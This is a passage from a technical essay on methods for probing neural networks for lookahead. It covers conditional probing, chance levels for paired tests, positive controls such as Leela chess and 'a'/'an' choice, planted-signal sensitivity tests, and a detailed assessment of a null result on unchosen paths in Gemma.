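where V is the family of probes and Y is the target.

The usual method is to train one probe on the hidden state h alone and another on the baseline B alone, then subtract the scores. This penalises h for lacking information that B already provides. In the third row of the maze table, this subtraction gives 0.72 − 0.72 = 0 bits, while conditional probing gives 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18 bits.

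Hewitt and colleagues found that the choice between simple subtraction and conditional probing affects real results. They used linear probes to predict parts of speech, with the vectors for individual words as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors faded, while the information from context lasted much longer. The choice of method did not change the pattern across layers for names and sentiment.

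Researchers can choose a baseline that suits the claim they are testing. For example, to test whether a hidden state contains anything about the token after next, they could use the next token as the baseline. A null result would then mean that the hidden state adds no readable information about the token after next beyond what the next token provides.

Conditional probing needs more training data than simple subtraction because the probe has more inputs, but it can also reveal when a probe has failed. A linear probe can give the hidden state zero weight, so the best linear probe can't do worse with the hidden state than without it. If the measured contribution is clearly negative, the probe has overfitted or trained badly, and the result is not evidence that the information is absent.

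### The chance level for pairs

Even a comparison with guessing can mislead when test items come in pairs. Suppose a researcher has pairs of mazes that differ in one rule, which changes the correct turn from left to right. She counts a pair as a success only if the probe gets both mazes right. A guessing probe that is right half the time can be expected to succeed on a quarter of the pairs only if its two guesses in each pair are independent.

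Let q be the probability that the probe gives different answers for the two mazes. If the answers are the same, exactly one is right, so the pair fails. If they differ, both are right or both are wrong, and a probe with no information about the turn gets both right in half of these cases. The chance level is therefore q/2.

| How the probe guesses | q | Chance of getting both right | Accuracy per maze |
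|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer twice | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Independently | 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| Always opposite answers | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Sion planned to use the 25% level. In simulations where the guesses were always opposite, that level gave a false positive every time, so Sion switched to accuracy per maze before collecting the data.

The same mistake can also cause a false null. Paired mazes are nearly identical, so a probe may often give the same answer for both. Suppose it gives different answers for only 20% of pairs, but gets both right in three quarters of those. It then succeeds on 15% of all pairs, and a researcher who expects 25% from guessing would report a null result. The correct chance level for this probe is 10%, and its accuracy per maze is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75% = 55%, which is five points above chance.

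## Would the method have found lookahead if it were there?

A probe may fail to beat a fair baseline because the network does not represent the future state, or because the method could not have found it in any network. A positive control helps distinguish these explanations. The researcher runs the same method on a case where she knows the target is present and checks whether the method finds it. If it doesn't, she can conclude little about the network from her null result. In Sion's study of unchosen paths, for instance, positive controls failed at first and passed only in follow-up experiments.

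### Kinds of positive control

The table lists five kinds of control, starting with the one that most resembles a claim about lookahead in a particular network.

| Control | What it has in common with the claim | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| A future variable of the same format and difficulty in the same network | Network, kind of target, amount of data | The form in which the network stores it |
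| A different network that is known to look ahead | Lookahead that arose through training | Network, task, form of storage |
| A network built to run a known algorithm | Lookahead at a known site | Unusually tidy hidden states |
| An easy variable in the same network, such as the current position in a maze | Network, probing software | The variable is not in the future and has a stronger signal |
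| A signal that the researcher adds to the hidden states | Network, labels, amount of data | The network did not compute the signal |

Of these controls, an added signal resembles lookahead least, but it is the only one whose strength the researcher can set, so it is worth using alongside one of the others.

Two variables have the same format if they have a similar number of possible values and lie a similar distance ahead. Their difficulty is harder to match. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict tokens in general text and rhyme words in couplets, using the same models and 1,000 training sequences for each task. In general text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better, although the rhyme word was also about eight tokens away on average. The distance and the type of probe therefore can't fully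 explain the failure in general text. But rhyme words are easier to predict, because the first line leaves only a few plausible words.

Evidence that a control contains the target should not come only from the kind of probe under test, since that would be circular. Interventions can provide independent evidence. When Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Gemma-3-27B is therefore the best of the three as a positive control for a plan stored at the line break.

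### Why an easy control is not enough

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, and each value in a scan reflects the activity of a great many neurons. Researchers train classifiers on patterns of these values, much as others train probes on hidden states.

Dubois (2013), in *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, looked for brain activity that identifies a familiar person, whether from a picture, a name or a voice. He found no significant evidence of it, even in regions where single-neuron recordings in human patients had revealed it. He then tested the method on data from macaques, where he could compare the scans with single-neuron recordings.

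Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) report this comparison in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*. Macaques process faces in a set of small brain areas called face patches. According to Discover magazine, the monkeys saw images of five men. The researchers tried to decode the man's identity and the angle of his face from both the single-unit recordings and the fMRI data.

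| Variable | Single neurons | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint (the angle of the face) | Decodable | Decodable in all face patches |
| Identity (which man) | Very strongly represented in the anterior patches | Not decodable |

The contrast was clearest in a patch called AL. Its neurons carried information about both viewpoint and identity, but the scans revealed only viewpoint. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to neurons that respond to the same identity being only weakly clustered. Suppose one value in a scan averages 10,000 neurons. If they all respond more to a left profile than to a right one, the average preserves the whole difference. If each neuron instead responds more to one of two men, chosen at random, the differences mostly cancel out and the average typically keeps about 1% of a single neuron's difference.

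In AL, viewpoint would have been an easy positive control for identity. It came from the same animals, brain area and scans, and it would have passed. A researcher who then concluded that AL does not represent identity would have been wrong. But scans can sometimes detect identity. Axelrod and Yovel (2015), in *Successful decoding of famous faces in the fusiform face area*, note that several earlier studies had used human scans to distinguish individual faces.

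A probe reads the exact numbers in a hidden state, so this kind of blurring doesn't arise by default. But averaging over positions can hide a plan stored at one of them, as in the rhyme example, even when the probe can still read an easy variable such as the current square in a maze. Testing the probe on an easy variable can therefore catch a software bug or mixed-up labels, but it can't show that the method is sensitive enough to detect a weaker signal.

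### Leela as a known positive

Leela's chess network is a better control for claims about lookahead, because both interventions and probes support the finding that it looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles likely to give a strong signal, using a much smaller network (390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million) to judge difficulty. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because no probe could reliably predict a later move that depends on an unpredictable reply.

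Jenner and colleagues trained the rank-32 bilinear probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. They report that other ranks worked about equally well and that the training settings made essentially no difference, so the probe's 92% accuracy is easy to reproduce. A method that misses a signal this strong has a serious fault, but finding the signal doesn't show that the method would detect a much weaker one.

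Replacing the hidden state on the later move's landing square had already shown that this square matters to Leela's present move. Jenner and colleagues then traced how the information travels. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads, each of which computes a weight for every pair of positions. In one head in layer 12, the researchers set to zero only the weight that lets the first move's landing square receive information from the later move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

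Another experiment blocked information about what the later move would achieve. Leela has attention heads whose weights follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the later move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information from the rook's landing square to any square except the one it came from. In 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

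The attention head in layer 12 also inspired the probe, which compares the same two squares in the same mathematical form. Jenner and colleagues knew where to look and what kind of probe to use before they trained it. A researcher searching an unfamiliar network has neither advantage, so to use Leela as a fair control, she should run her own method on it without building in that knowledge. If she uses linear probes on one hidden state at a time, she should test whether those probes can predict Leela's later move. She should also cut the control's training data to the size of her own study's. If her main experiment has only 400 examples, a control trained on 15,000 puzzles would overstate the method's sensitivity.

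The choice of puzzles also matters. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles, so they are a more demanding control.

In a later study of Leela, Cruz probed for successive moves in puzzles with seven-move solutions. Accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low but still above that of an untrained network. These moves can test how weak a signal a method can detect. If a method finds the third move but not the seventh, its failure on another network can't rule out a signal as weak as the seventh move's. The probes also recovered information about the opponent's moves, but replacing the hidden states on the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The opponent's moves are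 a weaker control because the evidence that Leela represents them comes mainly from probes.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They converted the hidden states after each layer into move probabilities and found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", where the correct move was the most probable at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The bilinear probe predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy on these puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Probes on untrained networks were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

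Setting the same attention weight to zero still had a large effect, lowering the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the forgotten puzzles. Lookahead was therefore active even though Leela chose another move, so a wrong move is poor evidence that a network did not look ahead. A control set that contains only correct outputs may also be easier than the cases a researcher wants to study.

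Researchers have also found planning in agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban, so a method can be tried on them as well as on Leela. But Leela and these agents process boards, so success on them does little to show that a method works on text.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

English grammar provides a natural control for language models. A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the next word, but the correct choice depends on that word's first sound, as in "an hour" and "a university".

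A correct article alone does not prove lookahead, because a model could choose "an" first and then find a word to fit. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether the word can determine the article, using three models of one to three billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1b). They found a direction in each model's token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They fitted these directions only to words whose spelling matches their sound, but the directions correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions in the models' test sets, including "hour".

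Kim and Lee then placed an invented word in a Chinese sentence and asked the models to translate the sentence into English. Chinese does not distinguish "a" from "an". As the researchers moved the invented word's vector along the sound direction, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorised an article for this word, so they must have used its artificial sound.

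The next experiment asked whether the hidden state just before the article already contains the word after it. For each layer, Kim and Lee trained a linear map

F(h) = Wh + b

from that hidden state h to the final hidden state one position later, from which the model predicts the noun or adjective. They passed the result through the model's own output layer and checked whether the actual word was among the five most probable tokens. They trained the map on 90,000 examples from Wikipedia, half with "a" and half with "an", and tested it on another 10,000. They kept only examples where the model's first choice was correct both for the article and for the next word.

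The word was among the top five about 90% of the time at the best layers, which were late in the network. The maps did much worse when a random word replaced the article. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the best scores were 81.8% with articles and 45.1% with random words. In French and Italian, where articles also depend on the next word, the scores were 94.8% and 91.4%, compared with 57.0% and 36.9% for random words.

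Part of this gap may reflect how little an article adds to the context. After "She ate", a model can often guess the food equally well before and after it writes "an". A random word such as "atomic" narrows down what comes next much more, so the following word is harder to predict without it. The 90% score also covers only words that the model predicted correctly, and a success requires only one of five guesses to be right.

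Interventions give stronger evidence that the models use the forecast. Kim and Lee used their linear map in reverse to find the direction that represents sound in the hidden state before the article. They changed the hidden state along that direction in 1,000 examples where the model preferred "a" and 1,000 where it preferred "an". At the best layer in each model, this switched the article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases.

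To use the choice between "a" and "an" as a positive control, a researcher should probe for the word after the article, not just whether it starts with a vowel sound. The hidden state before the article already contains the model's prediction of "a" or "an", so a probe can infer the sound from ordinary next-token prediction. Alternatively, the researcher can give the baseline the article and measure what the hidden state adds.

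The control improves on Leela because a researcher can run it on the same language model she wants to study and draw almost unlimited examples from ordinary text. She should again limit the training set to the size used in her main experiment. But the target is only one word beyond the next token, so finding it does not show that the method could find a rhyme eight tokens away. The control would also be a poor guide to which layer to search, since these forecasts were strongest in late layers, while Pal and colleagues found general information about later tokens in the middle layers of GPT-J-6B.

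### Networks with a known algorithm

A researcher can avoid some doubt about what a network computes by building it herself instead of training it. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. She could write a program that reads a small maze, computes the next two turns and stores the second at the last token of the map. She would then know which layer, position and directions hold the second turn, and could check whether her search finds it.

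Success on a network compiled with Tracr is less informative than failure. Tracr normally gives each variable its own directions in the hidden state, with little of the unrelated information found in trained networks. Almost any linear probe should find a target there, so failure probably means there is an error in the code or the search.

Later work has tried to make the test more realistic. InterpBench, a 2024 collection, contains small transformers trained to follow specified algorithms, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary networks. Researchers can also use an ordinary trained network whose algorithm has already been worked out. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2024 study that worked out the algorithm of a small transformer trained to find paths in trees. None of these networks is as large or as complex as a modern language model.

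### Planting a signal of known strength

A researcher can also add a signal to the hidden states that she wants to study. Suppose each maze has a label y, which is +1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn. The test works as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels so that they no longer have any relation to the hidden states. If several items come from the same text or maze, preserve that grouping.
2. Choose a random direction u of length 1 and replace each hidden state h at one site with h + (yε/2)u. The average hidden states of the two classes are now ε further apart.
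3. Rerun the whole method, including any averaging, the choice of site, the probe's training and the significance test.
4. Repeat this many times with new labels and directions, and record how often the method reports a signal.
5. Do the same for other values of ε and plot the detection rate against ε.

The detection limit is the smallest ε that the method finds reliably, for instance in 80% of repetitions. With 100 repetitions, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

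Rerunning only the final probe would overestimate the detection rate. If the method reduces the hidden states to their most variable directions, it may discard the planted signal, and if it first chooses among 62 layers, it may choose the wrong one. Both failures should count as misses because either could also hide a real signal.

The effect of ε depends on how much the hidden states already vary. In the earlier Gaussian example, every coordinate varies independently with variance 1, so the distance Δ between the two class centres equals ε and the best possible accuracy is Φ(ε/2). The table applies this to hidden states with 5,376 coordinates, 10,000 training examples, 1,000 independent test items and one site, using the earlier formula for a probe that has to learn its direction from the data.

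| ε | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of the trained probe | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 51% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 53% | 53% |
| 0.60 | 62% | 55% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 57% | 99% |

The detection limit is about 0.6, so a null result would be good evidence against a linear signal that allows 65% accuracy, but not against one that allows 55%. A researcher interested in signals as weak as the second needs more data. With ten times as many training examples the limit falls to about 0.36, and with ten times as many test items it falls to about 0.32.

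Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. If Σ is their covariance matrix and the states are roughly Gaussian, the distance that determines the best possible accuracy is

Δ = ε√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

Suppose a hidden state has 1,000 independent directions, of which 100 have a variance of 1 and 900 have a variance of 0.01. If a signal with ε = 0.1 lies along a random direction, a probe can reach about 68% accuracy, because part of the signal falls in the low-variance directions, where there is little noise. If a signal of the same size is confined to the 100 high-variance directions, the probe can reach only 52%.

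So a test that uses only random directions may make the method look more sensitive than it is. It would be sensible to plant some signals along directions that the network uses for known variables, and to report the best possible accuracy as well as ε. A known variable also gives a natural scale for ε. When Kim and Lee varied the sound of their invented word, they measured its position relative to the averages for consonant-initial and vowel-initial words, so a strength of 1 meant the normal distance between those averages.

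This test covers only the kind of signal that the researcher plants. To plant a nonlinear signal, she could choose two random directions, u and v, and give each maze two random signs, a and b, whose product is the label. She would then add (ε/2)(au + bv) to the hidden state. A linear probe would stay at chance however large ε became. The best possible probe would do worse on this signal than on a linear one. In the equal-variance case with ε = 2, it could reach 84% on the linear signal but only 73% on the product.

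Putting the two signs at different positions would test whether the method can find distributed information. Each such signal has its own detection limit, and a low limit for linear signals does not show that the others are low.

### What if the network uses an unknown code?

A critic can object that no positive control is enough. Leela stores a later move on particular squares, and the language models in Kim and Lee's study store a word's sound along one direction. Another network might store its plans in a form nobody has imagined, and a method that passes every control could still miss them. The macaque study supports this worry, because it found that viewpoint and identity are arranged differently within a single patch.

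If a plan affects the output, later layers must be able to use it, which limits how strangely the network can encode it. In a standard transformer, each layer first takes weighted sums of the hidden states, then combines them through attention and a small neural network. A probe with the same structure as the next layer could, in principle, compute anything that layer computes. But the labelled target may become readable only after several layers of computation, so this answers only part of the objection.

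Interventions help because they don't require decoding the plan. Replacing an entire hidden state changes whatever it contains, however it is encoded. Jenner and colleagues used this method to identify the important squares before they trained a probe. The method still needs two inputs that differ in the right way, and replacing one position at a time may have little effect if the network also stores the information elsewhere.

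Even if the critic is right that some possible codes escape every available method, a null result can still rule out the kinds of code that the controls cover, down to their detection limits. It can also support a comparison between targets. If the same method finds the word after an article but not a word eight tokens ahead, the first is more readable with that method, whatever other codes the network might use.

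The objection does limit how confident anyone should be that a plan is absent altogether. Suppose the odds that the network represents the target are even before the test, and the method detects 95% of the codes covered by its controls, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. If the controls covered every plausible code, a null result would lower the probability that the target is present to about 5%. If there is a 30% chance that the network would use a code the method cannot detect, the probability falls only to 25%. Even perfect detection of the covered codes would leave it at 23%, so collecting more data with the same method would barely help. Getting lower requires a method that can detect more kinds of code, with controls to show that it does.

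## How well does a preregistered null about unchosen paths hold up?

Sion's *Before the Choice* tests whether a language model that chooses one of two routes represents the route it rejects, and gives enough detail to check the null results against all six requirements. Sion preregistered the first test, fixing the hypothesis, the analysis and the criterion for success before looking at the test data. The probe failed that test, but follow-up work showed that it could not even read names printed in the prompt. A redesigned experiment then gave a second null result, which is more informative but only exploratory.

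The study is a single-author preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to replicate it or reply.

### The task, the model and the sealed data

Sion gave the model small graphs, called worlds, written out as lists of rules. Each world starts with a choice between two actions, A and B, which lead to separate branches. Each branch passes through states with arbitrary names and ends in a reward. The model had to reply with only the letter of the better action. A separate program traced every path to find the correct choice and the states on both branches.

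The original target was the last state on the unchosen branch. Sion dropped it after finding that, in all 300 pilot worlds, it was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it from the reward alone. The new target was the second state on the unchosen branch, in worlds where each of the two branches had three states before the last one. The probe had to pick the right name from the six names of these earlier states.

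A null result means little if the model cannot do the task, so Sion screened several models first. Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose correctly in 9 of 16 two-step worlds (56%), below the required 70%. Three larger models were also tested: OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct scored 55%, Qwen3-32B 61% and Gemma-4-31B-it 100%. On new worlds, Gemma chose correctly in all 60 two-step cases and 48 of 60 four-step cases.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an optional thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Sion recorded hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the study doesn't cover plans the model might form while writing out its reasoning.

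Each family of worlds contained 16 variants of the same graph. The main test paired worlds from variants that changed the unchosen branch but not the correct choice. A pair counted as a success only if the probe predicted the right state in both worlds. Independent guesses among six names would succeed on 1/36 of pairs, or 2.8%.

Sion generated 300 families (4,800 worlds) for development and another 300 for the test, with no names or prompts in common. After training and selecting the probes on the development data, Sion froze them and opened the test set once.

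### The preregistered result

The probe was bilinear. It scored each candidate name c as

s(c | z) = zᵀUVᵀe(c),

where z is the hidden state at the last prompt token and e(c) is the average of the model's input vectors for the tokens in the name. These input vectors are the same wherever a token appears, so e(c) contains nothing about the name's place in the graph.

Sion fitted 408 versions of this probe, one for each combination of 17 vectors (out of the 62 recorded for each world), two ranks, four strengths of weight decay and three random starts. The best version had rank 8, so it reduced z and e(c) to eight numbers each before comparing them. It had 2 × 8 × 5,376 = 86,016 weights.

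To pass, the probe had to beat each of four baselines on the test set. The 95% interval for each difference in accuracy, calculated by resampling families, had to be entirely above zero.

| Predictor | What it uses | Share of pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.020 |
| Prompt average | Average input vector of the prompt's tokens | 0.000 |
| Shuffled targets (best of three) | The same hidden states, with targets shuffled between families for training | 0.020 |
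| Text and choice | Seven features of the text and the model's answer | 0.195 |
| Elimination | Probes for four of the other states, then a guess between the two names left | about 0.020 |

Of the 293 qualifying pairs, the probe got 6 right and the text-and-choice baseline got 57. The probe failed the test because it beat only the prompt average.

This null result is precise, and a larger test set would hardly have changed the conclusion. The 95% interval for the probe's score runs from 0.007 to 0.038. If the two answers in a pair are independent, the upper limit corresponds to identifying the right state in 19.5% of worlds (√0.038), compared with 16.7% for guessing.

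The probe did much worse than a baseline that used simple features of the text, which suggests that the probe was weak, as with the coloured doors earlier. In development, the best version had scored only 0.030 on validation pairs and 0.071 on the pairs it was trained on. Overfitting can't fully explain these results, because the probe also did badly on its own training data.

Sion's plan ruled out changing the probe at that point, because a researcher who keeps adjusting a method until it succeeds can fool herself. But the plan did not require the probe to find a known target first. Such a positive control, with a pass mark, would probably have exposed the problem before Sion used up the sealed data.

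### Names that the probe could not read

Sion went back to the development data to find out why the probe had failed. Linear probes could read the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy, and the difference in reward between the branches with a score of about 0.93. The bilinear probe could not identify even the first state on the chosen branch, even though the prompt prints that state's name on the same line as the action. A control that used the text identified that state easily.

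Sion attributes this to the fixed name vectors, e(c). One possible reason, which other research suggests but Sion does not propose, is that the last token may hold a pointer to a name instead of the name itself. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models mark things that belong together, such as a shape and its colour, by attaching matching vectors to both.

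Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and foods. They replaced the last token's hidden state with one from a different list and watched how the answer changed. The hidden state partly encoded the position of the right item in the list. In one small Gemma model, it contained such retrieval information at layers 16 to 18.

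If Gemma 4 similarly stores a pointer like "the state in the fifth rule", the activation at the last token may have little in common with the name's input vector, and more training data would not fix that. The choice of layer would also matter, since the pointer may be present at only a few layers.

Sion then replaced each fixed name vector with the hidden state that the model computes when it reads that name in the prompt. Accuracy rose to about 96% for the first state on the chosen branch. For the second state on the unchosen branch, the target of the preregistered test, it was as high as 82% on single worlds and about 69% on pairs.

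However, this success did not show that the model represents the unchosen branch. Only two states lie two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a probe that can identify the chosen one can identify the other by elimination. Sion built a control that did this, and it got 81.8% of pairs right, compared with 68.8% for the probe. No amount of data could have separated the two explanations, because the target allowed both. Sion had prepared a new confirmatory test, but suspended it before generating any worlds.

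### Matched worlds and a corrected test

The redesigned worlds make elimination useless. Each branch now splits again into a path to a reward and a path to a dead end, and the probe has to identify which path on the unchosen branch leads to the reward.

Suppose the model rejects the branch containing state K, and K leads to both P and Q. Two later lines of the prompt are "P leads to R" and "Q leads to S", where R leads to the reward and S to the dead end. In the matched world, P and Q trade places in those two lines, so Q replaces P as the right answer. The correct action, the chosen branch and the set of names stay the same. Sion also had to lengthen the dead ends, because the number of times each name appeared had revealed the answer.

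In what Sion calls the late order, the lines that introduce P and Q come before the lines that change. The hidden states for P and Q are therefore identical in both worlds, and Sion confirmed that they matched to the last bit in 1,000 pairs. A probe that used only those hidden states and the model's choice would give the same answer in both worlds and be right in exactly one. In a balanced set of pairs, any real advantage over 50% must involve the hidden state at the last prompt token.

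The statistical test also needed repair, because the planned chance level of 25% for pairs gave false positives every time in the simulations with opposite guesses. The replacement scores each world separately and averages the scores within each family. If the probe has no information, a family's average is as likely to be a given distance above 50% as below it. So the test randomly flips the signs of these distances many times and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the real one. In 5,000 simulated datasets of each kind, it gave false positives in 2.5% of cases with independent guesses and 2.2% with opposite ones, in line with the intended 2.5%.

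### Making the positive controls pass

In the first run, with 2,000 worlds, the probe identified the unchosen continuation 47.9% of the time (p = 0.75). Sion had decided in advance that a null result would count only if the same method could identify the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, at least 80% of the time. It did so only 39.9% of the time, so Sion classified the result as inconclusive.

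Part of the problem was the choice of layer. Sion had picked layer 56 by how well the probe did on the unchosen continuation, and since those scores were close to chance, the choice was nearly random. At layer 40, the positive control reached 75.2%. The first run also had too little training data, even for an easy target. As the training set grew from about 218 worlds to 421 and then 852, accuracy on the control rose from 39.4% to 62.1% and then 75.2%, and it was still rising steeply at the end.

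Sion added 3,000 worlds, bringing the total to 1,000 families. The final experiment used 700 families for training, 100 new ones for choosing the layer and 200 new ones for evaluation. This time Sion chose the layer using only the positive control, and layer 40 again did best on it.

| Target | Accuracy on new families | 95% interval | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch | 0.886 | 0.855 to 0.915 | 0.083 |
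| Continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.720 to 0.795 | 0.50 |
| Continuation of the unchosen branch, late order | 0.521 | 0.480 to 0.557 | 0.50 |

The chosen continuation is the better of the two controls because it has the same format as the real target and also lies in the future. But its score pools all the variants, and in some of them the hidden states for the candidate names differ between the matched worlds. For a stricter comparison, Sion later selected 26 families in which those hidden states were identical. In these families, accuracy on the chosen continuation was 0.712 (interval 0.596 to 0.827), so the method can find this kind of signal at the last token, at least when it is strong.

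Neither control tests whether the method could detect a weak signal. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on emotion in audio, reports a clean null result on physiological data after all the positive controls had passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. Sion's controls leave a similar gap, because even the chosen continuation produced a gain of more than 20 points. Planting artificial signals of known strength would have shown how weak a signal the method could detect.

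### What the second null rules out

The interval for the unchosen continuation runs from 2.0 points below chance to 5.7 points above it. Its width implies a standard error of (0.557 − 0.480)/(2 × 1.96), or about 2 points. The one-sided 5% upper limit used in equivalence tests is then 0.521 + 1.645 × 0.02, or about 0.554. The p-value of 0.18 implies a slightly larger standard error of 2.3 points, which raises the limit to 0.559. The experiment therefore rules out a six-point gain over chance for this probe, but not a five-point gain.

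A p-value of 0.18 also does not mean that chance fits the result better than every small gain would. The table shows how probable a score of 0.521 would be at various true accuracies, relative to its probability at 50%, assuming normally distributed errors with a standard error of 2 points.

| True accuracy | Relative probability of the observed score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 52% | 1.7 |
| 55% | 0.6 |
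| 57% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.0007 |

The result is strong evidence against a true accuracy of 60% and almost no evidence against 55%. It fits 52% slightly better than it fits chance.

A small average gain could also come from a strong representation in a minority of worlds. Suppose the model represents the unchosen continuation in a fraction f of worlds, where the probe decodes it as accurately as the chosen one (0.756), and that the probe is at chance in the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 0.5 + 0.256f, which is below 0.557 when f is below about 0.22. The experiment therefore can't rule out a model that represents the unchosen continuation in one world out of five.

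The null result does support a comparison between the chosen and unchosen continuations. If the unchosen continuation were as readable as the chosen one, the probe would have scored far above the top of its interval. In the 25 families that allowed a direct comparison, the chosen continuation scored 26 points higher (interval 12 to 40). Sion treats this difference as a hypothesis for future work because the comparison was unplanned, there were few families, and only the unchosen branch had its rules in a controlled order.

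Sion decided against a sealed follow-up. A test with 600 families would have had a power of about 0.35 if the true gain were 2 points, roughly the advantage already observed. That power implies a standard error of about 1.27 points, so a power of 0.80 would require about 1,900 families, or about 3.2 times as many.

This is a good reason not to present another failure to reach significance as a refutation, but a weaker reason not to run the test. If the true gain is zero, a 600-family test would have had an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of about 3.2 points (2.49 × 1.27), roughly half the size of the gain that the existing data exclude. If the true gain is five points, the test would have had about a 98% chance of detecting it. Money was probably not the obstacle, since Sion puts the cloud costs of the whole project at about $4.24.

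### Where else the unchosen path could be

Reordering the prompt raised the probe's accuracy to 0.703, with an interval from 0.648 to 0.758. In the early order, the rules that differ between the matched worlds come before the lines that introduce P and Q, so the hidden states for those names can already reflect which one leads to the reward.

The names alone do not explain this result. A control that used only their hidden states scored 0.445, and one that added the model's choice scored 0.487. The strongest control, which used an average last-token state for each choice, reached 0.517. The probe seems to need both the names' hidden states and the particular state at the last token. Sion ran this comparison after seeing the main results. Sion also trained the controls on a mixture of variants, which may have weakened them.

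The early result rules out the broad claim that the unchosen continuation can't be read from any part of the network, at least for worlds in that order. It doesn't show that the model simulated the rejected path, because the model could have marked P as leading to a reward when it read the rules, or worked backwards from the reward.

It also suggests probing the lines that decide between P and Q in the late order. Those lines come after the names, so the model could store the answer there. The probe reads only the names and the last prompt token, so it would miss the answer unless the model copied it to that last token.

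Copying it would do little to help the model choose between A and B. That choice depends on which branch has the better reward, and exchanging P and Q doesn't change that. The model could trace both branches to the end, compare the rewards and keep no information about the route. The earlier finding that the last token contains the difference in reward is consistent with this, although a rule of thumb about the printed numbers might produce the same difference.

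*Internal Planning in Language Models* pooled hidden states from every prompt position and every layer except the last, and got a positive result. It used path-finding problems with two correct paths and one decoy, and measured how much information the hidden states before the output shared with each path. On short paths, the hidden states of a model trained on next-token prediction shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model did not take as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45.

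The Gemma result makes a search limited to the last token harder to defend, but it does not contradict Sion. Sion's models were small and trained on the task itself, and their unchosen path was as good as the chosen one, while Gemma's rejected branch was worse.

### Scoring the two null results

| Requirement | Preregistered test | Redesigned experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capable probe | Not met: it could not read names printed in the prompt | Partly met: it read two known targets, but Sion tried only low-rank bilinear probes |
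| Enough data | Partly met: enough test pairs, but the probe hardly learned its training data | Partly met: it excludes a gain of six points, and the learning curve covers only the positive control |
| Search over sites | Weak: one position, 17 vectors | Weak: one position besides the names, and one layer in the final evaluation |
| Controls and baselines | Met | Met |
| Positive controls | Not met | Partly met: both passed, but with strong signals from the chosen branch |
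| Conclusion no wider than the test | Met | Met |

The preregistered test is strongest on procedure and weakest on sensitivity. It establishes that one frozen probe failed, and reveals almost nothing about Gemma.

The redesigned experiment is better evidence, even though it was exploratory. This matters most for positive findings, because a researcher who tries many analyses will eventually find one that appears to work. Here the layer was chosen without reference to the unchosen continuation, and the evaluation families were new. The concern applies more to the comparisons that Sion added afterwards. The bigger problems for the null are that the experiment used only one position and one type of probe, and preregistering the same experiment would not have solved either. Like the preregistered test, the redesigned experiment also covers only worlds in which the model chose correctly, which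 excluded more than a quarter of its worlds.

Sion does not infer absence from any of these results. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines claims about how models explain themselves, similarly holds that a negative result from one intervention at one site supports only the verdict "not established". That verdict is right for the preregistered test.

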